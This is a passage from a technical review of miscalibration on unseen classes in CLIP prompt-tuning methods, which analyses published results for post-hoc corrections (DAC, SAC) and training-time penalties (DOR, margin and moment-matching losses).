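If this description is right, miscalibration on the unseen classes began to grow before the main loss of accuracy, so lost accuracy can't be the whole cause, although it may contribute in the last stage. Lv and colleagues call this evidence "illustrative rather than causal", and it covers only one method on one dataset. MaPLe is also not usually badly miscalibrated on StanfordCars. In the first version, which trained MaPLe for five epochs, its unseen-class ECE on that dataset was 3.01, slightly below zero-shot CLIP's 3.22. The marked rise in the new experiment probably came from longer training or different settings.

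### Dividing the error into lost accuracy and added confidence

Lost accuracy accounted for the larger part of CoOp's shift towards overconfidence on unseen classes, according to the earlier rough calculation from Wang and colleagues' (2025) averages.

The same calculation works for any method. Subtracting the lowest possible mean confidence before tuning from the highest possible one after it gives

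$$\text{added confidence}\;\le\;\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{before}}+\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{after}}-\text{lost accuracy}$$

These are the results for five methods on the unseen classes, in percentage points:

| Method | Lost accuracy | Added confidence, at most |
|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 12.6 | 6.6 |
| DePT | 9.3 | 9.9 |
| CoCoOp | 1.9 | 8.9 |
| MaPLe | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| KgCoOp | 2.1 | 7.0 |

CoOp is the only method for which the limit shows that lost accuracy contributed more than increased confidence. DePT loses almost as much accuracy, but its confidence could have risen slightly more than its accuracy fell. CoCoOp and MaPLe lose little accuracy on average, so any large shift towards overconfidence would have to come mostly from increased confidence. KgCoOp's ECE is slightly lower than zero-shot CLIP's, so there is no increase to attribute to either cause.

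CoOp may not have raised CLIP's mean confidence. On DTD, Wang and colleagues (2024) found CoOp overconfident in every bin that contained images. If the same holds on the other datasets, CoOp's mean confidence was about 76.3%, its accuracy plus its ECE. Zero-shot CLIP's was between 69.7% and 78.9%, depending on whether it was underconfident or overconfident. Tuning could then have lowered mean confidence by up to 2.6 points or raised it by up to 6.6. The mean confidence of both models would settle the question, but researchers seldom publish it, although they need it to compute ECE.

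Averages can also hide datasets where lost accuracy matters a great deal. MaPLe lost 0.4 points of accuracy on average in the 2025 results of Wang and colleagues, but in the first version of Lv and colleagues' paper it lost 13.6 points on FGVCAircraft, while its confidence rose by at most 9.5. On Flowers102, it lost 10.0 points and its confidence rose by at most 9.6. The limits for DTD and EuroSAT are too loose to show whether accuracy fell more than confidence rose.

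On the tissue images of pathMNIST, by contrast, most of the shift comes from added confidence. CoOp lost 13.1 points of accuracy on the unseen tissue types. If its calibration error there is all overconfidence, its mean confidence rose from at most 60.0% to 92.9%, a rise of at least 32.9 points that accounts for at least 71% of the shift. DePT's results are almost the same. It lost 14.7 points of accuracy and gained at least 32.3 points of confidence.

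The other four tuned models that Wang and colleagues (2025) tested on pathMNIST also lost accuracy on the unseen tissue types, but their ECE fell. MaPLe, for example, lost 9.3 points, and its ECE went from 15.27 to 13.47.

### How accuracy can fall while confidence rises

Lower accuracy and higher confidence can come from the same movement of the text features. For a fixed image feature *f*, if tuning moves the text features of classes *a* and *b* by Δ*w_a* and Δ*w_b*, the difference between their logits changes by

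$$\Delta(z_a-z_b)=s\,f\cdot(\Delta w_a-\Delta w_b)$$

Tuning changes the difference between two text features only if it moves them differently. For trained classes, training on labelled images steers these movements towards larger leads for the right class. The unseen classes have no labelled images to guide the movements, so the changes may favour the right class on one image and the wrong class on another.

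Suppose a model is choosing between two unseen classes. Its preferred class leads by 1 logit on every image, giving a confidence of 73%, and 73% of its predictions are correct. Tuning then adds 2 logits to this lead on half of the images and subtracts 2 on the other half, regardless of which class is correct.

| Images | New lead | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead increased | 3 logits, same class | 95% | 73% |
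| Lead reduced | 1 logit, other class | 73% | 27% |
| All | 2 logits on average | 84% | 50% |

A calibrated model becomes overconfident by 34 points, 23 from lost accuracy and 11 from added confidence. Its average contrast stays at 0.46 logits because the additions and subtractions cancel. Average contrast would therefore not show even the loss of discrimination in this case, but the share of images with positive contrast would.

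Real tuning isn't this random. Some of what a prompt learns about trained classes can help with unseen ones, as when PromptSRC raises accuracy on EuroSAT from 64.00% to 74.13% in the results of Lv and colleagues. But the example shows why the explanations based on spreading text features and weaker discrimination can both be true. The sign of an image's contrast determines whether the prediction is right, and the prediction margin largely determines how confident it is. A calibrated model becomes overconfident when its margins grow or stay the same while fewer images have positive contrast.

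Contrast has an advantage over feature divergence for methods like MaPLe, which also tune the image encoder. It uses the similarities between images and texts, so it reflects changes in both image and text features. A change in the image features can make a correct prediction wrong even if the distances between text features stay the same.

Accuracy and margins together also help explain results that neither explains alone. KgCoOp can lose accuracy on DTD and still become better calibrated if zero-shot CLIP was underconfident and the penalty kept the margins small. ProGrad can lose as much accuracy as MaPLe and still have a lower ECE if its margins grew less. Testing this would require recording each unseen-class image's contrast and prediction margin before and after tuning, for methods that lose the same amount of accuracy, such as ProGrad and MaPLe.

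## Corrections applied after tuning

A temperature fitted on the trained classes does not carry over to the unseen ones, so correcting confidence on the unseen classes requires other information. Two proposed methods do this without labelled images of those classes. Distance-aware calibration (DAC) lowers the model's confidence in a class if tuning has moved its text feature away from those of the trained classes. Shift-aware calibration (SAC) lowers the confidence on an image if tuning has changed its logits a lot. Both methods rescale the logits and leave the tuned model unchanged.

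### Distance from the trained classes

Wang and colleagues (2024), who proposed DAC, first plotted the features of DTD in two dimensions. The text features of the trained and unseen classes lay further apart with CoOp than with zero-shot CLIP. They then measured the distance for each unseen class with a score called proximity. To compute it, one finds the *K* trained classes whose text features lie nearest to the unseen class's text feature *w*, averages the distances to them, and takes the exponential of minus that average:

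$$P(w,\mathcal{W})=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{w_j\in\mathcal{N}_K(w,\mathcal{W})}\lVert w-w_j\rVert\Big)$$

Here 𝒲 is the set of text features of the trained classes. Proximity is 1 at a distance of zero and falls as the distance grows. Wang and colleagues set *K* to 5, though a single neighbour gave most of the benefit in their tests. Since all text features have length one, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.875, and 0.8 to 0.68.

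Wang and colleagues grouped the StanfordCars test images by predicted class and plotted each class's confidence and signed error against its proximity to the trained classes. Their conference slides show proximities from about 0.35 to 0.55, which correspond to average distances from 1.05 down to 0.60. Classes farther from the trained ones tended to get higher confidence, and the model was more overconfident on them. A temperature fitted on the trained classes did not remove this pattern.

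Tuning may not cause all of this correlation. A car with an unusual name may have a text feature far from those of all other classes, trained or unseen. This allows a larger gap between its score and the next highest, and so higher confidence, even in zero-shot CLIP. The plots cover only tuned models, so they don't show how much of the pattern existed before tuning.

### Distance-aware calibration

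DAC deals with this by comparing each class's proximity before and after tuning. If *w* is the class's text feature in zero-shot CLIP and *w′* its text feature in the tuned model, the factor for class *c* is

$$\gamma(c)=\frac{P(w'_c,\mathcal{W}')}{P(w_c,\mathcal{W})}=\exp(d_c-d'_c)$$

where *d* and *d′* are the average neighbour distances before and after tuning. For each image, DAC looks up the factor of the predicted class and multiplies all of the image's logits by it. If the predicted class is a trained one, the factor is 1.

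Suppose tuning increases a class's average neighbour distance from 0.5 to 0.8. The factor is exp(−0.3), or 0.741, which has the same effect as a temperature of 1.35. If there are two classes and the top one's logit is 2 higher, the gap shrinks to 1.48 and the confidence falls from 88.1% to 81.5%.

Factors of this size are close to the strongest corrections DAC makes in practice. In the slides, factors range from about 0.75 to 0.95 on StanfordCars and from about 0.65 to 1.05 on SUN397. Even a factor of 0.65 would only lower 88.1% to 78.6%. Factors above 1, which raise confidence, occur when tuning moves a class closer to the trained ones.

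The table gives the average unseen-class ECE that Wang and colleagues report for the seven methods, along with the number of datasets on which DAC lowered it.

| Method | Before DAC | After DAC | Datasets with lower ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 13.84 | 7.00 | 11 of 11 |
| CoCoOp | 6.29 | 4.82 | 9 |
| MaPLe | 5.77 | 4.61 | 8 |
| ProGrad | 4.22 | 3.74 | 8 |
| ProDA | 4.27 | 3.99 | 6 |
| PromptSRC | 3.84 | 3.63 | 8 |
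| KgCoOp | 4.36 | 4.32 | 6 |

DAC halves CoOp's calibration error but barely reduces KgCoOp's. This fits how DAC works, because KgCoOp's penalty keeps text features near their original positions, so most of DAC's factors should be close to 1. KgCoOp's small improvement in ECE comes entirely from FGVCAircraft, and its average ECE over the other ten datasets rose very slightly.

DTD, which has a small test set, also accounts for more than half of the average improvement for both CoCoOp and MaPLe. DAC's clearest failure is with ProDA on FGVCAircraft, where it raised the ECE from 5.36 to 7.40.

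The three methods that were worse calibrated than zero-shot CLIP on unseen classes (CoOp, CoCoOp and MaPLe) still have a higher ECE than its 4.43 after DAC. On FGVCAircraft, CoOp's ECE is still 17.38. DAC helped less with FLYP, lowering the average ECE from 13.27 to 10.40.

DAC takes very little computation because its factors depend only on the class names and can be computed once. On ImageNet, it lowered CoOp's unseen-class ECE from 10.69 to 5.67 in 0.13 seconds. Density-ratio calibration, which uses the images, lowered it to 8.08 in 15.88 seconds. Using both lowered it to 3.29, so the images provide useful information that the distances between text features don't capture.

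### Whether distance is the reason DAC works

CoOp is overconfident on most datasets, so almost any method that lowers its confidence would improve its calibration. DAC's improvement is evidence that distance matters only if it exceeds the improvement from softening every class by the same amount. The closest comparison is the temperature fitted on labelled images of the unseen classes, which reached an ECE of 7.56. DAC reached a slightly lower ECE of 7.00 without any such images. A more direct test would be to shuffle DAC's factors among the unseen classes. If the ECE stayed near 7.00, the gain would come mainly from the average amount of softening rather than from distance.

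Distance from the trained classes also may not matter in itself. In the standard test, the model chooses only among unseen classes, so the trained classes' text features don't appear in the softmax. Suppose tuning moved every unseen text feature by the same vector, away from the trained ones. The logits of the unseen classes would all change equally (ignoring the rescaling to length one), so the probabilities would stay the same, but DAC would still lower the confidence.

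Distance can therefore only be an indirect sign of the cause of the overconfidence. It may still be useful if the classes that tuning moves farthest from the trained ones are also those whose text features fit their images worst.

### Logit shift

Lv and colleagues look at the logits instead. For one image and *N* candidate classes, the logit shift is the average absolute difference between the similarities that the tuned model and zero-shot CLIP give:

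$$z=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N}\big|\cos(f',w'_c)-\cos(f,w_c)\big|$$

The features with a prime come from the tuned model. This version of the formula uses cosine similarities before CLIP multiplies them by 100, so *z* = 0.01 means the logits changed by 1 on average.

The July 2026 version of their paper supports this signal mainly with the StanfordCars run described earlier. In that run, MaPLe's logit shift kept growing after accuracy on the unseen classes had levelled off, while the ECE fell and then rose.

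This curve could arise because tuning steadily raises the confidence of a model that starts out underconfident. Zero-shot CLIP seems to be underconfident on the unseen half of StanfordCars, because sharpening its predictions there lowers its ECE from 3.22 to 1.35, according to the appendix of the paper's 2025 version. As its confidence rises, the model would first become better calibrated and then overconfident. On a dataset where zero-shot CLIP is already overconfident, the same rise would make calibration worse from the start, unless accuracy rose with it.

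Lv and colleagues also support the signal with an analysis of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information can detect curved relations that a correlation would miss. But it has no sign, so a high value would not show whether a large shift goes with overconfidence or underconfidence, and a correction must distinguish the two.

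### Shift-aware calibration

SAC turns the shift into a factor and multiplies the image's logits by it:

$$\gamma=1.10\cdot e^{-15z}$$

The factor is 1 when *z* = ln(1.10)/15, or about 0.0064, which is an average change of 0.64 logits. A smaller change raises the confidence and a larger one lowers it. SAC-Plus, the stronger variant, squares the factor when it is below 0.9 or above 1 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The same rule and thresholds appear in the 2025 version, where the method was called contrast-aware calibration.

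These are the effects on a two-class prediction with a confidence of 88.1%:

| Logit shift *z* | SAC factor | Confidence with SAC | SAC-Plus factor | Confidence with SAC-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 90.0% | 1.21 | 91.8% |
| 0.005 | 1.02 | 88.5% | 1.04 | 88.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 86.9% | 0.95 | 86.9% |
| 0.02 | 0.81 | 83.6% | 0.66 | 79.1% |
| 0.03 | 0.70 | 80.3% | 0.49 | 72.8% |

Squaring makes the factor jump from 0.90 to 0.81 at a shift of about 0.0134. Two nearly identical images on either side of this point can therefore get noticeably different confidences, 85.8% and 83.5% in this example.

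SAC-Plus lowered average ECE on unseen classes from 5.31 to 4.19 across five methods and 11 datasets. Average ECE fell for all five methods, most for MaPLe (7.80 to 5.35) and least for KgCoOp (3.98 to 3.85). ECE fell in 36 of the 55 combinations of method and dataset and rose in the other 19. About 70% of the total reduction comes from FGVCAircraft and DTD. SAC-Plus raised MaPLe's ECE from 3.01 to 4.52 on StanfordCars, the dataset that Lv and colleagues use to illustrate the signal.

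Unlike DAC, SAC-Plus also changes confidence on the trained classes, where it lowered the average ECE from 4.39 to 3.31. KgCoOp and ProGrad, which stay close to zero-shot CLIP and are underconfident on these classes, improved most because SAC-Plus raises confidence when the shift from zero-shot CLIP is small. Lv and colleagues compare SAC-Plus on these classes only with binning methods. Wang and colleagues got a lower average ECE for the same five tuning methods, 2.72 from nearly the same starting point, by fitting an ordinary temperature on the trained classes.

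### Problems with SAC's formula

SAC-Plus raises a model's confidence even if tuning has hardly changed the model. When *z* is zero, as it is for zero-shot CLIP, the formula multiplies the logits by 1.21. In the 2025 results of Lv and colleagues, this correction improved zero-shot CLIP's calibration on the unseen classes of seven datasets but worsened it on four. On ImageNet, its ECE rose from 2.10 to 5.92. KgCoOp stays close to zero-shot CLIP, and its ECE on ImageNet also rose, from 1.91 to 4.85. The ImageNet test set is large, so chance does not explain these rises.

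The results also depend heavily on the two constants. Replacing 15 with 20 gives an average ECE of 6.35 over the five methods, and replacing 1.10 with 1.05 gives 5.74. Both are worse than no correction. Lv and colleagues measured these alternatives on the same datasets as their main results and list the manual choice of settings as a limitation. A user with a new dataset has no labelled images of the unseen classes to check whether 15 and 1.10 suit it.

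The 2025 version also contains two different results for what should be the same setting. Removing the constant 1.10 leaves exp(−15*z*), the same as setting the constant to 1, but the average ECE is 10.07 in the comparison that removes it and 8.22 in the one that sets it to 1. This 1.85-point difference is larger than SAC-Plus's average gain of 1.12 points.

The 2026 version lists an ECE of 4.71 for PromptSRC with basic SAC (without the squaring), which is worse than the 4.29 for PromptSRC without correction. The 2025 version lists 3.84 for the same test, and its results for basic SAC average exactly 4.71 over all five methods. The 2026 version also gives two values for PromptSRC with DAC, 4.55 and 5.28, and 5.28 is exactly DAC's average over the five methods. Both 4.71 and 5.28 are therefore most likely averages mislabelled as PromptSRC results, so the 4.71 is not good evidence that basic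 SAC harms PromptSRC.

### Logit shift is not contrast

The same logit shift can occur with higher, lower or unchanged contrast. Contrast compares an image's true class with its closest wrong class in one model, while logit shift compares two models and ignores which class is true. In 2025, Lv and colleagues nonetheless presented the shift as a proxy for contrast, arguing that CLIP's logits are the similarities used to compute contrast.

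Suppose an image has cosine similarities of 0.25, 0.24 and 0.20 to three classes in zero-shot CLIP, and the first class is the true one. Its contrast is 0.01 and its confidence is 72.7%. Here are three ways in which tuning could change the similarities, each with a logit shift of 0.02:

| Similarities after tuning | Contrast | Prediction | Confidence | Confidence with SAC-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
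| 0.27, 0.26, 0.22 | 0.01 | Right | 72.7% | 64.5% |
| 0.27, 0.22, 0.18 | 0.05 | Right | 99.3% | 96.3% |
| 0.23, 0.26, 0.22 | −0.03 | Wrong | 93.6% | 82.9% |

In the first row, all three similarities rise by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax output. The tuned model therefore gives the same probabilities as zero-shot CLIP, yet SAC-Plus lowers the confidence by eight points. Such uniform changes are plausible in prompt tuning because all classes share the learned context, which could move their text features in a common direction. A simple remedy would be to subtract each model's average similarity over the classes before comparing the two models.

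In the other two rows, tuning helps on one image and hurts on the other, but SAC-Plus multiplies the logits by 0.66 in both cases. The size of the shift does not indicate whether tuning helped.

Another weakness appears with many candidate classes, because the shift averages over all of them while confidence depends mostly on the top few. Suppose that, with 500 classes, tuning raises the top class's similarity by 0.05, lowers the runner-up's by 0.05 and leaves the others unchanged. The top class's lead over the runner-up grows by 10 logits, but the shift is only 0.0002, so SAC-Plus would raise the confidence further.

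SAC also requires more computation than DAC for some methods. Where tuning leaves the image feature unchanged, comparing it with both sets of text features adds little computation. With MaPLe and PromptSRC, every image must also go through the original image encoder, which roughly doubles the computation needed to encode images. The 2025 version's claim that the correction does not slow inference therefore doesn't hold for these two methods.

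### Conflicting results for DAC

The DAC paper reports that DAC improves calibration in all seven tuning methods tested. Lv and colleagues tested it on five of these and found that it worsened calibration in four.

| Method | Wang and colleagues, before | With DAC | Lv and colleagues, before | With DAC | With SAC-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoOp | 6.29 | 4.82 | 5.44 | 5.70 | 4.24 |
| KgCoOp | 4.36 | 4.32 | 3.98 | 4.11 | 3.85 |
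| MaPLe | 5.77 | 4.61 | 7.80 | 5.91 | 5.35 |
| ProGrad | 4.22 | 3.74 | 5.04 | 6.13 | 4.04 |
| PromptSRC | 3.84 | 3.63 | 4.29 | 4.55 | 3.47 |
| Average | 4.90 | 4.22 | 5.31 | 5.28 | 4.19 |

On the unseen half of ImageNet, CoCoOp's ECE with DAC was 1.61 in the results of Wang and colleagues and 7.85 in those of Lv and colleagues. Differences between the tuned models don't seem to be the main reason, because the ECE before correction was nearly the same in both studies (1.65 in one and 1.62 in the other). The two groups must have multiplied the logits by quite different factors.

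Lv and colleagues' version of DAC seems to have lowered confidence much more than Wang and colleagues' original. On FGVCAircraft, where tuned models are very overconfident, it reduced ProGrad's ECE from 10.19 to 3.03, while the original reduced it from 13.18 to 10.46. On Food101, where there was little overconfidence to remove, it raised ProGrad's ECE from 1.52 to 4.24, while the original lowered it slightly.

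Why the factors differed is unclear. CoCoOp gives each class a different text feature for every image, so applying DAC requires choosing which one to use, and the two studies may have chosen differently. Lv and colleagues also trained CoCoOp for 20 epochs instead of 10, which may have moved its text features further. Neither explanation applies to ProGrad, which has fixed text features and had the same main training settings in both studies.

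Two later papers appear to offer independent tests of DAC, but most of their numbers come from the original study. Sharifdeen and colleagues list the same DAC results for CoOp and MaPLe on every dataset as Wang and colleagues do. The DAC averages of Ahamed and colleagues for the seven older methods are those of the original study without ImageNet. Both papers set these numbers beside uncorrected results from their own runs, which can make DAC look better or worse than it is:

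- For KgCoOp, Ahamed and colleagues show an ECE of 3.90 without correction and 4.57 with DAC, so DAC appears to do harm. In the original study, it hardly changed KgCoOp's average over the same ten datasets.
- For ProDA, they show 9.03 without correction and 4.15 with DAC, which looks like a large success. In the original study, the average over these datasets only fell from 4.54 to 4.15.
- Sharifdeen and colleagues list 4.32 for KgCoOp with DAC on ImageNet. That is its average over all 11 datasets in the original study, where the ImageNet value was 1.83.

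Ahamed and colleagues add results for HiCroPL and MMRL, two newer methods that learn vectors on both the text and the image side. DAC raised HiCroPL's ECE from 3.69 to 3.75 and MMRL's from 3.72 to 4.95. Together with the five tests in Lv and colleagues' study, this makes seven independent tests of DAC, and it raised the average ECE in six of them. The exception was MaPLe, the worst calibrated of the seven methods. None of the tests included CoOp, where DAC's reported gain is by far the largest and where almost any softening of the predictions should help.

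SAC has had even less outside testing. Ahamed and colleagues describe the 2025 version but don't include it in their comparison. In the two groups' own studies, DAC brings the five methods to an average of 4.22 and SAC-Plus brings them to 4.19, so neither is clearly better.

### What a correction can do for human review

DAC and SAC multiply all of an image's logits by one positive number. Like temperature scaling, this doesn't change which class has the highest logit, so it can't restore lost accuracy.

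However, they can change which images the model is most confident about. Suppose the model is choosing between two classes on each of two images. The predicted class leads by 2 logits on the first image and 1.8 on the second, which gives confidences of 88.1% and 85.8%. If DAC's factor is 0.741 for the first image's predicted class and 1 for the second's, the first confidence falls to 81.5%, below the second. A single temperature can't reverse this order with two classes, though it sometimes can with more.

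The order of the confidence scores matters when a person checks the model's least certain predictions. Suppose the model assigns 100 images to a class far from the trained ones, with a confidence of 88.1%, and gets 70 right. It assigns another 100 to a class near the trained ones, with a confidence of 85.8%, and gets 85 right. A reviewer with time for only 100 images would check the second group and find 15 errors, although the first group contains 30.

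| Ranking | Images the reviewer checks | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected confidence | Near class | 30 |
| Confidence with DAC | Far class | 15 |

Here DAC halves the number of errors that get through, although it corrects none of the model's predictions. If the far class had been the easier one, with 85 predictions right against 70, the same change of order would have doubled the errors from 15 to 30. DAC helps the reviewer only if the classes it softens most are also those with the most mistakes. SAC would have to meet the same condition for individual images, but it applies the same factor to equal shifts, whether they correct a prediction or spoil it.

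There is limited evidence on how DAC affects users who accept every prediction above a fixed confidence. On DTD, CoOp's predictions with a confidence above 90% were overconfident by 18.6 points before DAC and underconfident by 0.9 points after it. For predictions between 80% and 90%, overconfidence fell from 41.6 points to 11.4. Wang and colleagues don't report how many images stayed above either level, so it is unknown how many more a person would have to review. DAC also changes which images fall in each range, so the figures before and after it don't cover the same set of images.

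Neither the DAC paper nor the SAC paper measures how well the corrected confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones. Both report ECE and three related calibration errors, but a model can do well on all four while ranking its predictions badly. Ahamed and colleagues warn that overconfidence can lead people to skip a necessary review, but their main experiments don't test this either. The closest evidence is a plot by Sharifdeen and colleagues of how many errors on unseen classes fall at each level of confidence, but it compares training losses and doesn't include DAC or SAC.

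The missing test would need only the confidences and labels already used to compute the ECE. One would sort the test images by confidence, assume that a person fixes any errors in the lowest 10%, 20% and so on, and count the errors left at each step, with and without the post-tuning correction.

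## Corrections built into training

Changing the training loss changes the prompt that the model learns, so it can restore lost accuracy, which a correction applied after tuning cannot. It also tests an explanation of the miscalibration, because if the explanation is right, preventing the proposed cause during training should prevent the miscalibration.

### Anchoring words outside the training data

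KgCoOp's penalty on the trained classes' text features protects calibration on unseen classes but leaves the model underconfident on trained ones. Dynamic outlier regularization (DOR), the correction that Wang and colleagues (2025) propose, applies a similar penalty to other words:

1. Take the nouns in WordNet, an English lexical database of over 150,000 words, and remove the names of the trained classes.
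2. Rank the remaining nouns by how similar their text features are, on average, to those of the trained classes in zero-shot CLIP. Keep the top 5,000.
3. At each training step, draw a random batch of *B* nouns. Compute each noun's text feature with the learned prompt (*w′*) and with the hand-written one (*w*), and penalise the difference.

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}+\lambda\Big(1-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\cos(w'_{b},w_{b})\Big)$$

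The weight λ is 8 for CoOp and 2 for other methods. For the aircraft dataset, the selected nouns include "airliner" and "jetliner". The list for human actions is less consistent, with "weightlifting" and "fitness" but also "musical style".

DOR lowered CoOp's average ECE on unseen classes from 14.58 to 6.49, with improvements on ten of the 11 datasets. It also raised accuracy there from 61.74% to 72.01%. The other methods show the same pattern:

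| Method | Gain in unseen-class accuracy | Drop in unseen-class ECE |
|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 10.27 | 8.09 |
| DePT | 6.35 | 7.08 |
| CoCoOp | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| MaPLe | 2.00 | 1.02 |
| CoPrompt | 1.21 | 1.27 |
| PromptKD | 1.01 | 0.72 |
| KgCoOp | 0.93 | 0.49 |

Methods that gained more accuracy tended to have larger drops in ECE, and the two changes are of similar size. For CoOp, accuracy rose by more than ECE fell. If the error was all overconfidence both before and after, CoOp's mean confidence rose slightly, from 76.3% to 78.5%. Without that assumption, the averages are also consistent with a fall in confidence. These results fit the earlier finding that lost accuracy accounts for most of CoOp's shift towards overconfidence.

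On the tissue images of pathMNIST, DOR must have worked mainly by lowering confidence. CoOp's ECE on the unseen tissue types fell from 61.28 to 14.99, while accuracy rose only from 31.58% to 35.68%. If the original error came entirely from overconfidence, mean confidence fell from about 93% to at most 51%. This agrees with the earlier breakdown of the error, where added confidence made up the larger part on this dataset.

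### Which words need anchoring

Wang and colleagues chose nouns related to the trained classes because they expected these to protect similar unseen classes best. To check this, they repeated the CoOp experiment with other choices:

| Words in the penalty | ECE, trained | ECE, unseen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.07 | 14.58 |
| Nouns close to the trained classes | 2.68 | 7.09 |
| Random nouns | 2.80 | 7.33 |
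| Nouns far from the trained classes | 2.95 | 7.72 |
| Actual names of the unseen classes | 3.13 | 4.34 |

Random nouns give 97% of the improvement that related nouns give, and distant nouns give 92%. These differences are too small to rank the three kinds with any confidence. The main results list 6.49 for what appears to be the same setting as the 7.09 here, a difference about as large as the one between related and distant nouns.

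Selecting nouns by Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity lowered CoOp's unseen-class ECE to 4.74. The two measures should yield nearly the same nouns for vectors of length one, so the choice of nouns probably doesn't explain the improvement.

All words share the learned context, which would explain why unrelated nouns help. If training is prevented from changing the context's effect on thousands of arbitrary nouns, it can't change the effect on an unseen class name much. The result doesn't depend on the pool containing unseen class names, since CoOp's ECE was 6.77 with all of them removed.

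The penalty can use the actual names of the unseen classes when the user knows them in advance. For example, a hospital that tunes a model on common conditions may already have a list of the rarer ones it wants to add, and it could use their names without having images of them. On the standard datasets, using the actual names brought CoOp's ECE slightly below zero-shot CLIP's 4.61. Wang and colleagues treat this as an unattainable ideal on the grounds that a user doesn't know the unseen classes in advance, and they caution that a short, fixed list may lead the model to overfit to those names.

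### What DOR costs on the trained classes

DOR should not constrain the trained classes, and its effect on their calibration was mostly small. CoOp's ECE on them fell from 3.07 to 2.67, and its accuracy stayed at about 83%. Trained-class ECE rose for the other eight methods tested, usually by less than half a point. The largest increases were for DePT (6.04 to 7.67) and CoCoOp (3.60 to 4.22).

Adding KgCoOp's penalty to CoOp gives an ECE of 5.82 on trained classes and 4.48 on unseen ones. Adding DOR instead gives 2.47 and 6.48. Anchoring the trained names, as KgCoOp does, therefore gives better calibration than DOR on unseen classes but worse calibration on trained ones.

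Wang and colleagues also replaced the trained names in KgCoOp's penalty with outside nouns, a tenth at a time. Calibration improved steadily on the trained classes but hardly changed on the unseen ones. So anchoring almost any set of words restrains overconfidence on unseen classes, while anchoring the trained names causes the underconfidence on trained classes.

In the DOR paper, Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler method. They fitted a temperature for each tuned model on labelled ImageNet images, then applied it to the other datasets. On unseen classes, this gave a lower ECE than DOR for KgCoOp (3.36 against 3.99), MaPLe (4.05 against 4.44) and PromptSRC (3.48 against 3.80), but a higher ECE for CoOp (7.96 against 6.49) and CoCoOp. On trained classes, it raised the ECE of all five methods, to between 6.68 and 9.12. Applying the temperature only when all the candidate classes are unseen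 would avoid that increase.

The same kind of penalty also reduces calibration error on unseen classes for methods that tune only the image side. Wang and colleagues anchored the image features of pictures from half of the ImageNet classes. Average unseen-class ECE across four datasets fell from 6.99 to 5.58 for visual prompt tuning and from 6.71 to 5.14 for CLIP-Adapter. About four fifths of the gain for visual prompt tuning came from DTD. Drift from the original model seems to matter on the image side too, though the problem is smaller there.

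### Larger and more even margins

Sharifdeen and colleagues (2026) start from the prediction margin, which they describe as too small on trained classes and inflated on unseen ones. They add two penalties to the cross-entropy loss. Let *m_i* be the contrast of training image *i* in logits, that is, the true class's lead over the closest wrong class. The margin loss rewards a high average and penalises variation within a batch:

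$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}}=-\alpha\,\overline{m}+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(m),\qquad \alpha=0.1,\ \beta=0.01$$

Suppose two images have margins of 2 and 6 logits. The average and variance are both 4, so the loss is −0.4 + 0.04 = −0.36. If both margins were 4, the loss would be −0.40. For the same average, the loss is therefore lower when every image has a moderate margin than when some have very large ones.

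Raising margins makes sense for underconfident trained classes but is risky for unseen ones. Sharifdeen and colleagues explain that when the top class is wrong, raising the margin widens that class's lead. This can't happen directly on a training image, because the loss uses the label to raise the true class's logit. But the learned context also changes the logits for images of unseen classes, where the wrong class's lead can grow because there is no label to correct it.

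Their experiments give this account some support. With MaPLe, the margin loss alone raised ECE on Flowers102 from 11.67 to 15.76 and on DTD from 12.16 to 13.92, but lowered it on EuroSAT from 11.68 to 6.01. The individual values for the ten datasets average 6.15 both with the margin loss alone and with plain MaPLe, so the margin loss by itself brought no overall gain. The paper instead prints an average of 5.09 for the margin loss, which would be an improvement on the 5.76 it gives for plain MaPLe.

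In a test of the settings on three datasets, raising α from 0.1 to 0.3 at the chosen β increased ECE from 5.66 to 9.50 on unseen classes and from 1.99 to 4.46 on trained classes. Margins can therefore become too large on trained classes as well.

Margin-based label smoothing, an older method that penalises large margins for each image separately, did not help either. It raised MaPLe's average ECE on both trained and unseen classes, from 5.76 to 9.30 on the unseen ones.

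### Matching the mean and the spread

The other penalty, called moment matching, is meant to stop the margin loss from distorting the text features. It compares the trained classes' text features as a group with the same group in zero-shot CLIP:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mom}}=\lVert\mu'-\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\Sigma'-\Sigma\rVert_F^2$$

Here μ is the mean of the text features and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how far they spread and in which directions. The primes mark the tuned model, and the second term sums the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices. Unlike KgCoOp's penalty, this loss doesn't hold each class's text features near their original values. If tuning only swapped the text features of "beagle" and "boxer", the mean and covariance would stay the same, so this loss would be zero and only the cross-entropy loss would penalize the swap.

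Moment matching keeps the overall spread of the text features close to zero-shot CLIP's, so it seems to directly test the idea that a wider spread causes overconfidence. With MaPLe, adding moment matching to the margin loss lowered the ECE on unseen classes from 6.15 to 4.48. Penalising the movement of each text feature separately gave an ECE of 5.17 and slightly lower accuracy.

Sharifdeen and colleagues found that the mean term of the loss typically pulls on the prompt about 17 times as strongly as the covariance term. The loss therefore mostly constrains the average position of the text features, not their spread. Training with each term alone would show which one improves calibration.

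With both penalties, CoOp's average ECE fell from 12.45 to 4.79 on the unseen classes and from 6.35 to 2.93 on the trained ones. Ordinary temperature scaling achieves nearly the same ECE on the trained classes, 2.96 in the same comparison.

Gains on unseen classes are smaller for methods with less error to correct. MaPLe's ECE fell from 5.76 to 4.23 and KgCoOp's from 3.71 to 3.33.

CoOp's average accuracy on unseen classes rose by one point, from 68.32% to 69.28%. If its original error was all overconfidence, mean confidence must have fallen by at least 6.7 points. DOR and these penalties therefore reduce ECE by similar amounts in different ways, and the kind that restores accuracy is better for a user who needs correct answers as well as well-calibrated confidence. However, CoOp had less accuracy to regain in this study, because it was 6.6 points more accurate before correction than in the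 DOR study. Accuracy also fell on two datasets, from 52.98% to 48.07% on DTD and from 64.68% to 56.70% on EuroSAT.

### M-PFT: separating and anchoring the classes

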